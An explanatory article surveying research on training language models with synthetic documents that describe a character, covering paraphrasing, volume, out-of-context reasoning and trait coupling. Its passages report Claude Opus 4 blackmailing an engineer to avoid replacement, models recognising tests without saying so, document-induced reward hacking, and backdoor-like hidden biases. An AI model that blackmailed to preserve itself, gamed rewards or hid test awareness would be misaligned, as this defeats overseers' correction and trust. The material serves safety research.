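# How much and how varied a character description a model needs before its behavior in new situations is settled

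## What does it mean to describe a character to a model, and when is its behavior settled?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It can learn to act out a character, or persona, which is a consistent set of traits, values and habits. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is one such character. In the training of language models, a character description is text that describes what a character is like, and the character may be invented or may be the assistant that users talk to. Some developers now train their models on thousands of machine-written articles, stories and memos about the assistant they want. No amount of text can cover every situation an assistant will meet, so developers depend on the model to stay in character in the situations left out. Experiments have to determine how much text this takes and how varied it must be.

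Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and picks up facts, styles and many characters. The result is a base model, which continues any text it gets and has no fixed role. Fine-tuning is any further, smaller round of training on chosen material. Post-training is the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, typically fine-tuning on example conversations and then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Developers can add text describing a character just before post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calls this step alignment midtraining. Many experimenters instead add the text to a finished assistant, which is cheaper.

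### Describing and demonstrating

A developer who wants an assistant to admit its mistakes can train it in two ways. Demonstration training uses example conversations in which the assistant makes an error and admits it, and the model learns to produce the assistant's lines. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses text about the assistant, such as a magazine piece on a product known for its candor, and the model learns from this text as it learned from web text in pretraining. In practice the two methods overlap, because a magazine piece may well quote the assistant's replies to users. Baines and colleagues found many such passages in their own descriptive corpus and had to filter them out to measure the effect of description alone.

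Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, taught models the same behaviors by demonstration and by description. The character was PRISM-4, a fictional model from a fictional company, with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. For the demonstration version, they trained on 3,000 conversations showing the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. For the description version, they wrote 40,000 documents about imaginary evaluations in which researchers had found that PRISM-4 had the behavior. Both versions showed the behavior more often than the untrained model did. The models trained on documents admitted to it more readily under questioning, which makes sense, since they had also learned statements about it.

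In those tests, a line in the prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4 without naming the behavior. That line is a cue, meaning something that leads the model to act as the described character. A cue can also come from training. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can act on a description it has met only in training, an ability known as out-of-context reasoning. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built on that finding with 1,000 documents about Ducky, a character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. Training on the documents alone left both habits at or near zero. The researchers then trained on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the rubber-duck style, and the model began to talk users out of their friendships as well. Across three invented characters and two models, the undemonstrated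 trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. The same question-and-answer training never brought it out without the documents, so the description had linked the two traits.

Describing a character in documents may have advantages over demonstrating its behavior in chats, though demonstration seems more direct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, who work on training Anthropic's Claude models, write in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that a document can follow a line of thought at length, or narrate what goes on inside a character, without the turn-taking of a chat. They also suspect that models take in new knowledge better from documents because they learned most of what they know that way.

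### Making the documents

The standard procedure for describing a character to a model comes from work on false facts. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) built on two earlier projects to make models act as if false claims were true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Later researchers adapted the procedure to characters with little change. Suppose a developer wants an assistant called Orrin that reports its own errors.

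1. The developer, or a language model working for the developer, writes a master description of several paragraphs. Wang and colleagues call it a "universe context", because it sets out a world in which the wanted thing is true, along with background and consequences. For PRISM-4 it was a story about researchers discovering the behavior.
2. From the master description comes a short list of key facts. "Orrin points out its own errors before the user notices them" would be one. PRISM-4 had about ten for each behavior.
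3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might naturally contain it: a product review, a help-desk log, a podcast transcript.
4. Each type branches into ideas for particular documents, such as a review by a bookkeeper who watched Orrin withdraw a wrong total.
5. The language model drafts one or more full documents for each idea, with the master description in view.
6. A model then criticizes each draft and rewrites it.

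A few key facts can be expanded into a large number of documents. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) described a fictional family of models that insert a special symbol into their answers whenever they take a prompt for a test. The description had 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, which makes 33,000 ideas. Generating up to ten documents per idea produced 164,470 documents, or about 90 million tokens.

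Researchers usually mix the synthetic documents with ordinary web text before training, often in equal parts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these two measures, their models tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

A language model asked for a thousand reviews tends to write the same few over and over. The branching is largely meant to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues generated about a hundred document types, split them into several thousand subtypes (such as a French podcast with a skeptical view of AI progress), and had Claude write several documents in a single session so that each could differ from the one before. They also banned common names such as Chen and Sarah. The pipeline in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) filters and resamples for diversity at both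 the type and idea stages.

Wang and colleagues at first reported that the last step, revision, helped a great deal. In June 2025 they added a correction. Because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the master description, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it and revision was fixing those errors. With the bug fixed, revision helped modestly. Slocum and colleagues then took a poor set of drafts and revised it with different aims. Making the documents agree with the master description and stating its content more plainly each helped a good deal. Making them more realistic mattered much less, and a second round of revision had no effect or did slight harm. These results concern facts, but they probably apply to characters too. If Orrin admits an error in one memo and hides one in the next, the model can learn little from the two memos together.

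### Volume, wording variety, breadth and depth

"More description" can mean at least four things. Volume is the total amount of descriptive text, in documents or tokens. Wording variety is the number of phrasings and text types that state the same content. Breadth is the number of traits and kinds of situation the description covers. Depth is how fully it describes each trait, including the character's reasons, inner thoughts, trade-offs and exceptions.

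Take an invented plan for Orrin: 10 traits, each shown in 50 situations, each situation written up in 4 text types with 2 phrasings apiece. That gives 10 × 50 × 4 × 2 = 4,000 documents. Breadth is the 500 combinations of trait and situation, and wording variety is the 8 versions of each combination. At 500 tokens per document the volume is 2 million tokens. If the budget stays at 2 million tokens, the developer can have more of one thing only by giving up some of another:

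| Plan | Traits | Situations per trait | Text types | Phrasings | Documents | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 10 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Broader | 20 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 4,000 | 500 |
| More reworded | 10 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Deeper | 10 | 25 | 4 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The broader plan doubles the number of traits but states each combination half as often. The more reworded plan states everything in 80 ways but leaves out nine tenths of the situations. The deeper plan gives each document room for Orrin's reasons but covers half as many situations. The developer can't tell from these numbers which plan will produce the most reliable Orrin.

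Document counts can mislead because documents vary so much in length. The larger of the two corpora in *Shallow Beliefs* has about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or about 3,600 tokens per document. Donnelly and colleagues had nearly three times as many documents but less than half as much text. Slocum and colleagues' standard set of 40,000 documents has about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate. Where a study reports both figures, tokens are the better measure of volume, though they don't show how many separate occasions the model had to learn from.

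Few studies vary one of the four quantities while holding the others fixed. The procedure makes this awkward because adding a key fact increases both breadth and volume, and adding a document idea may introduce a new situation along with new wording. Kutasov and colleagues compared corpora of different sizes, but the smaller ones were slightly different mixtures rather than random samples of the larger. They acknowledge that this slightly confounds the comparison but expect no noticeable effect. Slocum and colleagues came closer to isolating one quantity by fixing the total at 40,000 documents and changing only the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. But a new prompt can change what a document is about as well as how it is worded, so breadth may still have varied along with wording. Their single-prompt condition also changed the kind of text, because it used paraphrases of the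 master description instead of documents.

### When behavior counts as settled

Wang and colleagues loosely defined a model's belief as behaving in line with a fact across a wide range of contexts. Character can be defined in a similar way, without deciding whether a model "really" has one. By this definition, which uses only measurable criteria, a behavior is settled when it appears at a high and stable rate across unseen situations, phrasings and repeated trainings, and when it persists under pressure and after later training.

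The first thing to measure is how often the behavior appears in new situations. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 new scenarios per model in which the behavior ought to appear, had a second model score how strongly each response showed it, and calculated the share that scored at least 5 out of 10. Hahm and colleagues asked the model 10 questions, sampled 10 answers to each, and reported the share of the 100 answers that showed the trait. These rates are meaningful only when compared with the rate for the same model without the training, which both teams also measured. It also matters whether the test situations were left out of the description, the demonstrations, or both. Baines and colleagues described a seven-rule charter in full, gave demonstrations for five of the rules, and tested the other two. Those two rules appeared in the description but not in the demonstrations, so the test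 was easier than one using a situation that appears in neither.

An average can hide a wide spread. With 50 independent scenarios, sampling alone makes a measured rate of 80% uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Answers also vary with the wording of the question. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about Claude's values answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. Training itself also involves chance. Hahm and colleagues' error bars show how much the results shift when one trained model answers again with a new random seed. They don't show whether a second training run on the same documents would have produced a model with the same habits, which a developer about to train a new model needs to know.

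The third measure is resistance to argument. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the implanted fact for four turns. Most of the plausible facts held up in both tests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a lighter method, in which the prompt lists the facts and the model has trained on only 200 to 500 documents for each one. This did better than prompting an ordinary model, but the implanted facts did not hold when a user pushed back over several turns. All these tests concern facts, and Slocum and colleagues list values among the things they did not study, so the measure needs some care when applied to characters. An assistant described as open-minded ought to change its mind when it hears a good argument, but the trait itself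 should hold. A debate test for a character therefore has to attack the trait, for example by urging Orrin to hide an error just this once, and not only one of the character's opinions.

Later training is the hardest test of whether behavior is settled, and the result depends on the kind of training. Wang and colleagues trained their altered models further on mathematical reasoning, which was unrelated to the implanted facts, and the facts remained. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of descriptive documents lasted through reinforcement learning, though that training aimed at harmlessness and so pushed behavior in the same direction as the documents.

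Baines and colleagues tried training that pushed against the described character. Their model, which chose ships for trading runs, first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when it costs money. It then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the ship chosen under the charter was also the most profitable one. In new cases where the charter and profit favored different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that openly favored profit, the figure fell to 13%. Yet in conversation both models knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. Asking a model about its character is therefore a poor way to find out whether the character has settled. Researchers have to observe what the model does when acting in character means giving something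 up.

### Honeypot tests

A honeypot test gives a model a motive and a chance to misbehave in a staged scenario, to see whether it does. In the best-known example, reported by Fortune (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it learn from emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic's safety report, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, says under the heading "opportunistic blackmail" that the model often threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values, according to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might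 Be Replaced*. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero for the later Claude Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's tests of this type, which also check for sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Blackmail scenarios are useful for studying character descriptions because Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, never mentions them, and the stories that Kutasov and colleagues trained on were not about blackmail. If training on those stories lowers the blackmail rate, the model must have generalized from the described character to a situation that the text did not describe. The researchers also used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, so the models could not have learned about it during pretraining.

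The weak point is that a model may notice the staging and behave better because of it. Developers usually check for this by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test, but these remarks are unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5% of the time when asked afterward, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to output a special symbol when it classified a prompt as a test. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity, and none could do so reliably.

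## Does repeating one description work, or must it be reworded?

The easiest way to get more descriptive text is to copy existing text. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tried this with seven invented chatbots, each defined by a single task. Pangolin answers every question in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Albatross gives wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. The training text contained no examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. The researchers then asked the model 100 questions per chatbot, naming the chatbot but not its task, and counted how many replies fitted the description.

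The best overall score was only 6%, compared with 2% for GPT-3 before the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. More repetition didn't help. Five passes through the data produced a lower score than one.

### Swapping copies for paraphrases

The researchers next had ChatGPT reword the descriptions. They wrote five versions of each by hand, showed ChatGPT a random sample of these, and asked for 30 varied sentences at a time until they had 300 per chatbot. Every sentence had to contain certain key phrases, such as "German", and the researchers checked by hand that none gave an example of the task. A typical sentence was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". GPT-3 scored 17% after training on these paraphrases.

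A further test kept the number of documents fixed and varied only the share that were paraphrases rather than copies. With no paraphrases, accuracy was close to 0%. With 10% paraphrases, or about 30 of the 300 documents per chatbot, it was already significantly above the untrained model's 2%. Neither more text nor a wider range of tasks can explain the gain, because the number of documents stayed the same and every description of a chatbot still concerned the same single task.

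Berglund and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations of other chatbots. They described three more characters, one of which answers in French, and included 50 example exchanges for each. They hoped the model would learn that descriptions predict behavior and apply this to the seven chatbots for which it had seen only descriptions. It seems to have done so to some extent when the descriptions were paraphrased, because GPT-3's score rose from 17% to about 37%. When the descriptions were merely copied, accuracy was no better than the untrained model's, even with the demonstrations.

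The average of 37% covers very different results for the seven chatbots. The table gives the scores of the largest GPT-3 and of the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, both trained with paraphrases and with demonstrations of the three other characters:

| Chatbot | Described task | GPT-3 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% |
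| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka alone adds 14 points to GPT-3's average, and its task is close to recitation. Pangolin, the best-known of the seven, failed completely in this version of the experiment. Later accounts tend to leave this out. For example, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the model as answering in German when prompted as Pangolin, which happened in other versions.

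In one of those versions, which was meant to be harder, the prompt left out the chatbot's name and referred to it indirectly, for example as the assistant made by Latent, an invented company. Some training documents linked Latent to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked Latent to German, so the model had to combine the two. The best overall score was 9%, even though the researchers had paraphrased both sets of documents. Scores stayed near zero on most tasks. The exception was answering in German, which GPT-3 models did for most questions under one prompt format. Prompt format also mattered in the easier version, where GPT-3's average score ranged from 5% to 42% across seven formats.

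Pangolin's German also appeared under reinforcement learning. The researchers asked a small LLaMA model, addressed as Pangolin, for film reviews in English. They gave it a small reward for positive reviews and a reward about ten times as large for replying in German, which the prompt never mentioned. Models trained on the 300 paraphrased descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions never found the larger reward. As with Hahm and colleagues' rubber duck, the description made possible a behavior that rarely appeared until further training.

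A model can still learn something from descriptions that are never reworded. In a separate experiment, Berglund and colleagues described 60 chatbots without any paraphrases, attributing the descriptions to two made-up news sources that disagreed. When one source was always right, GPT-3 named the task given by that source 98% of the time. But it only had to name the chatbot's task, not perform it.

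### What a model learns from a fixed text

Berglund and colleagues left open why paraphrasing helps. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) offer an explanation in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch only on these biographies, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with the same kinds of question about the other half.

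With one biography per person, a model could recite the text almost perfectly after reading it 540 times. It nevertheless answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Much of that came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time and which always stood directly after the person's name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, failed in the same way. Changing the biographies worked much better:

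| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each in a random order | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences did more than rewording them. A model is trained to predict each word from the words before it. One of the invented people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta. If her biography always gives these facts in that order, the date, town, university and subject always come before "Meta". The model can then learn that someone with this birth date who went to MIT works for Meta, without connecting Meta with Anya. The question "Which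 company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains her name but none of those details, so a model that has learned this can't retrieve the answer. If the order changes between versions, the employer sometimes comes first, and her name is the only clue that always appears before it.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. In a model trained on one biography per person, in the standard order, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In a model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. The researchers also gave the models only a person's name, and the probes' accuracy in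 this test closely tracked how well the same model answered questions.

This explanation applies only partly to character descriptions. Training on three hundred copies of a sentence about Pangolin probably teaches a model to complete that sentence, which may not help it respond to a prompt that pairs Pangolin's name with a question about the weather. But a one-sentence description contains hardly any earlier detail that the model could wrongly rely on, so the fixed wording must limit the model in some other way, perhaps by tying the task to one exact phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were also trained only on biographies, and naming an employer is simpler than switching languages.

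Rewording some people's biographies also improved accuracy on people whose biographies were not reworded. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people kept their single biographies, and the later training on questions and answers covered only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from encyclopedias and books did not have this effect, so the celebrity biographies seem to have helped because they resembled the others in form. The probes suggest that the model learned from the celebrity biographies to attach facts to names, and then did so for everyone.

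With characters, though, thoroughly rewording the descriptions of some of an assistant's traits may not make its other traits easier for the model to use. Before GPT-3 was trained on the description of Pangolin, it had been trained on text about many real people in many different wordings, yet it still could not use a description that came in only one wording.

Adding questions and answers to the training data can also help, even without paraphrases. When Allen-Zhu and Li included them from the start for half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. They recommend using both methods, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late.

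### Rewording in newer models

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found the same problem with repeating a sentence in two models newer than GPT-3, both from the Qwen3 family. They taught these models invented facts, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For one version they repeated the statement in two fixed formats, and for the other they wrote 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in an everyday setting, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

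Each answer received a lenient and a strict grade. When asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model earned lenient credit for replying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, but strict credit only for concluding that the vessel would melt. After training on repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on lenient grading than on strict, so they often stated the fact without using it. After training on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact.

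The varied examples spelled out some consequences, so the models may simply have seen the kind of reasoning the test required. To rule this out, the researchers trained a model on 24 different prompts that only asked it to recall or restate the fact. The difference between lenient and strict scores still shrank, from 27.4 points to 5.4. This is good evidence that varied wording alone helps a model apply what it has learned.

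Repetition also made the model worse at recalling other facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another and then asked about the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when all the facts had been taught as repeated statements and 46% when all had been taught as varied examples. To find out which facts' wording was responsible, they then taught one early fact followed by ten others. Accuracy on the early fact was 8% to 9% when the later facts were repeated statements, whichever way the early fact had been taught, and 44% to 48% when the later facts were varied examples. About two thirds of the wrong answers they examined after repetition contained one of the later facts instead. Training on one repeated sentence changes a model's internal numbers more than the same amount of training on varied text, which may be why it interferes with other facts.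 If traits behave like facts, a developer who adds a trait to a finished assistant by repeating one sentence could make its earlier traits harder to bring out.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting information in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with fine-tuning the model on it. One set of sentences introduced fictional celebrities by name, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was almost always right with all the sentences in the prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning on them. It could evidently make the inference, but fine-tuning had taught it the link only from name to description.

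The researchers used the first ability to improve the second. They had a language model reword each training sentence and reverse its order. They also had it read the whole training set and write out what followed from combining its parts. Fine-tuning on the expanded set brought accuracy close to that of the prompt. Superficial variety helped less. In another data set, each invented comparison, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", appeared ten times after different openings like "Did you know that". Fine-tuning on this set alone still did worse than the prompt, and adding restatements of the comparisons themselves improved it considerably. A pipeline that changes only how each document begins is therefore unlikely to be enough.

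Lampinen and colleagues got better results when they split documents containing several restatements into separate training examples. They suggest that when the first statement is already in context, the model can predict the second too easily to learn much from it. For an assistant description, this would favor putting ten wordings of a trait in ten separate documents.

### Pangolin again

These newer studies concern facts. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) returned to characters in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Their three chatbots were Pangolin; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels. They wrote five question-and-answer pairs about each chatbot by hand and expanded them to 300 with a language model, much as Berglund and colleagues had done.

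The researchers' first experiment reversed the original question. They placed replies typical of one chatbot in the conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves. This tests abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation. For a string of German replies, that explanation was that the speaker was Pangolin. GPT-4o gave that name at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% after none. It did not manage this for the other two chatbots, and Axolotl's replies made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed with all three. Each chatbot had 300 reworded descriptions, so the amount of rewording can't account for the differences between chatbots. The researchers considered whether Pangolin's name was easier to produce because it takes fewer tokens, but this would not explain why GPT-4o also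 described Pangolin's behavior more often than the others'.

The second experiment had a clearer result. The researchers trained GPT-4o over seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. A copy that had first learned the descriptions was starting half its words with vowels, on average, after four rounds, while a copy without them needed all seven. The descriptions made the habit easier to learn from examples, though again only in the larger model.

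Imran and colleagues did not include a model trained on copied descriptions, so their study shows what 300 rewordings can do but not how much of the effect came from the rewording. The trained models also learned to give shorter answers of similar length, because the pipeline varied the phrasing of the descriptions but kept them all about the same length.

The number of paraphrases is therefore a poor measure of how much they differ. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a more objective check based on compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more than varied text. The models' developers used it on synthetic pretraining documents that showcase different kinds of reasoning. By this measure, the documents from an early version of their pipeline lacked variety, but those from the final version were nearly as varied as natural text. The same check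 would work on documents about a character.

### What rewording leaves out

A paraphrase adds no new trait or situation. Suppose the developer of Orrin, an invented assistant, has 300 versions of the sentence "Orrin points out its own errors before the user notices them". A model trained on them may well learn to apply the sentence in prompts that look nothing like it. But none of the versions covers an error made by a colleague, or a manager who asks Orrin to keep quiet until the contract is signed. The model has to generalize to those cases from the one behavior described, however many paraphrases it is trained on.

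Lampinen and colleagues' hardest test was of this kind. They invented a system of 110 categories of animals and objects. For some categories, the training documents stated only which larger group they belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. Restating the documents and writing out their implications helped with reversed statements and with simple deductions about other categories. The sparsely described categories remained difficult, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. Berglund and colleagues' Albatross is a clearer case, since it scored zero despite 300 paraphrases of its description.

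A memo in which Orrin withdraws a wrong total and loses a sale as a result is more than a paraphrase, because it shows him acting on the trait in a new situation and to his own disadvantage. Some of O'Neill and colleagues' 24 examples also went beyond restatement in this way, so their control, which used only recall and restatement, is better evidence of the effect of rewording alone.

These experiments give little support for writing 80 versions of everything, as the "more reworded" plan for Orrin does. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only five versions of a biography to raise accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%, and gains from paraphrasing generally level off early. Five may be too few for a trait a model has to act on, but nothing in these experiments suggests that an eightieth wording would help as much as covering a new situation.

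## Why can a model know a description and still not act on it?

Varied wording makes a description easier for a model to use, but the model may still not act on it. For example, Hahm and colleagues' documents about Ducky, a rubber duck, came in six styles, from encyclopedia entries and news articles to novel excerpts, yet on their own they never made a model discourage friendships.

The researchers' two other characters gave the same result. Acaciawl strongly prefers owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. After training on the documents alone, the models never named the acacia as their favorite tree or gave conquest as their goal. They began to show these traits after further training on answers about owls or quantum mechanics. Hahm and colleagues call it a behavioral coupling when training a model to show one behavior also makes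 it show another.

### Cues that bring out the second trait

To check whether any further training would have had this effect, the researchers took models that had learned the documents and trained them on similar habits that the documents didn't describe. These were a love of eagles or cats instead of owls, an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics, and explaining science in the style of Mickey Mouse or a classroom teacher. The models picked up the new habits completely but showed the second trait in at most 10% of answers. After training on the described habit, the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed it in 49% to 93%.

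For Acaciawl, the documents may have caused part of this result. The instructions for writing them included a rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree, so a model trained to love eagles would be following the rule if it did not name the acacia. But the instructions for Quanquer and Ducky had no such rule, and the results were much the same.

A system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) can also work as a cue, as further training does. Hahm and colleagues wrote three for each character that told the model to show the first trait but didn't mention the second. Models that had learned the documents showed the second trait about half the time, while those that had not learned them never did. The rate varied with the prompt's wording. "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing" led to talk of conquest in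 62% of answers, compared with 21% for "Your strongest interest is in quantum mechanics and quantum computing".

Hahm and colleagues also changed the model's internal activations directly. An activation is the vector, or long list of numbers, that represents a token at a given layer of the model's network. They averaged the activations over answers that showed a trait and subtracted the average over contrasting answers. The result is a steering vector, v. Adding it to an activation h while the model writes, which gives h + αv, pushes the model toward the trait, and the number α sets how strongly. Steering toward the first trait brought out the second in models that had learned the documents, but never in the model that hadn't.

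| Cue given after the documents | Acaciawl: acacia is its favorite tree | Quanquer: aims to conquer humanity | Ducky: discourages friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on two similar, undescribed habits | 0% and 9% | 0% and 10% | 0% and 4% |
| Instruction to show the first trait | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steering toward the first trait, best setting | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The steering figures overstate the effect because the researchers tried all 32 layers at several strengths and reported the best result. Each setting had only ten answers, so 70% means seven. All the other rates also come from ten test questions, with ten or more answers to each. For Acaciawl, the ten questions are rewordings of "What is your favorite tree?" The zeros in the control conditions are good evidence that the documents created a link between the two traits, but ten questions aimed directly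 at a trait can't show how reliably it would appear in ordinary use.

Couplings can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues wrote another 1,000 documents for each character, linking its second trait to a third. Ducky's described an AI that wants an exclusive relationship with the user and recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates, to cause trouble between friends. The new documents left out Ducky's name and the rubber-duck style, and a second language model checked that no document in the collection described the first and third traits together. Training on the rubber-duck style still led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. The third trait appeared in 71% of answers for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl. The model had connected the two sets of documents through a shared trait, even though they had no name in common, so a developer who checks each document separately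 could miss the link.

The link does not always work in both directions. When the researchers demonstrated the second trait instead, the first appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but never for Ducky. They suspect that the training answers interfered. The 1,000 answers discouraged friendships in an ordinary voice, which may have taught the model not to talk like a rubber duck.

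### A longer list of traits

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a description of about fifty traits rather than two. The paper recreated a model from an earlier experiment in which four teams had tried to uncover its hidden goal. The description was spread across documents about the odd preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even where it doesn't belong. The paper counts 52 such biases in the documents, but 51 when dividing them up for later training.

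After training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the documents, the researchers collected answers to ordinary requests and scored each by how many of the biases it catered to. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They held out five biases by removing every example that a classifier flagged as relevant to any of them. After this training, the model catered more often even to the held-out biases, which the documents had described but the preference training had not rewarded.

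The result depended on the type of training. When the researchers trained the model only on demonstrations of high-scoring answers, it catered to the held-out biases less often than it had after training on the documents. They suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but the answer ignored it. A model trained on pairs learns only from the differences between a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one, and both would have ignored that bias. A model trained on single answers also learns the omission. If this explanation and the similar one for Ducky's missing voice are both right, a demonstration that omits a described trait where it would be natural can count as evidence against that trait. For example, if an invented assistant, Orrin, is described as reporting his own errors, training on conversations in which he makes a mistake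 and says nothing could undo part of that description.

The biases share one motive, which is to please the reward model. Sheshadri and colleagues found some internal evidence that the model had connected them. One feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activity, was active when the model added a film recommendation, an unnecessary decimal place or a reminder to vote, and also when it read the documents about the biases. But the same feature responds to chemistry and technology in general, so it doesn't clearly indicate a motive. The researchers also tested biases that appeared in none of the documents by describing each one in a news article in the prompt. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow such a preference when the article attributed it to a reward model rather than to, say, a mathematician, and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. So the motive may not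 extend far beyond the biases in the documents.

### Documents that worked without demonstrations

In some experiments, documents changed a model's behavior without demonstrating any of the traits. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude, one in which it always reward hacks when it gets the chance and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking at length but contained no examples of it.

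The researchers trained several base models on one set of documents or the other. They then showed the models a few example conversations in which the assistant behaved well, and gave them tasks with a temptation to cheat. A base model from the Haiku line, Anthropic's smaller models, reward hacked in 4.1% of its answers before the training, compared with 7.2% after training on the first set and 2.9% after training on the second. For the largest model in another series, the rate was 4.7% before training, 9.1% with the first set and 3.5% with the second. In two smaller models from that series, behavior did not respond to training on one of the sets, and the researchers could explain only one of these two cases.

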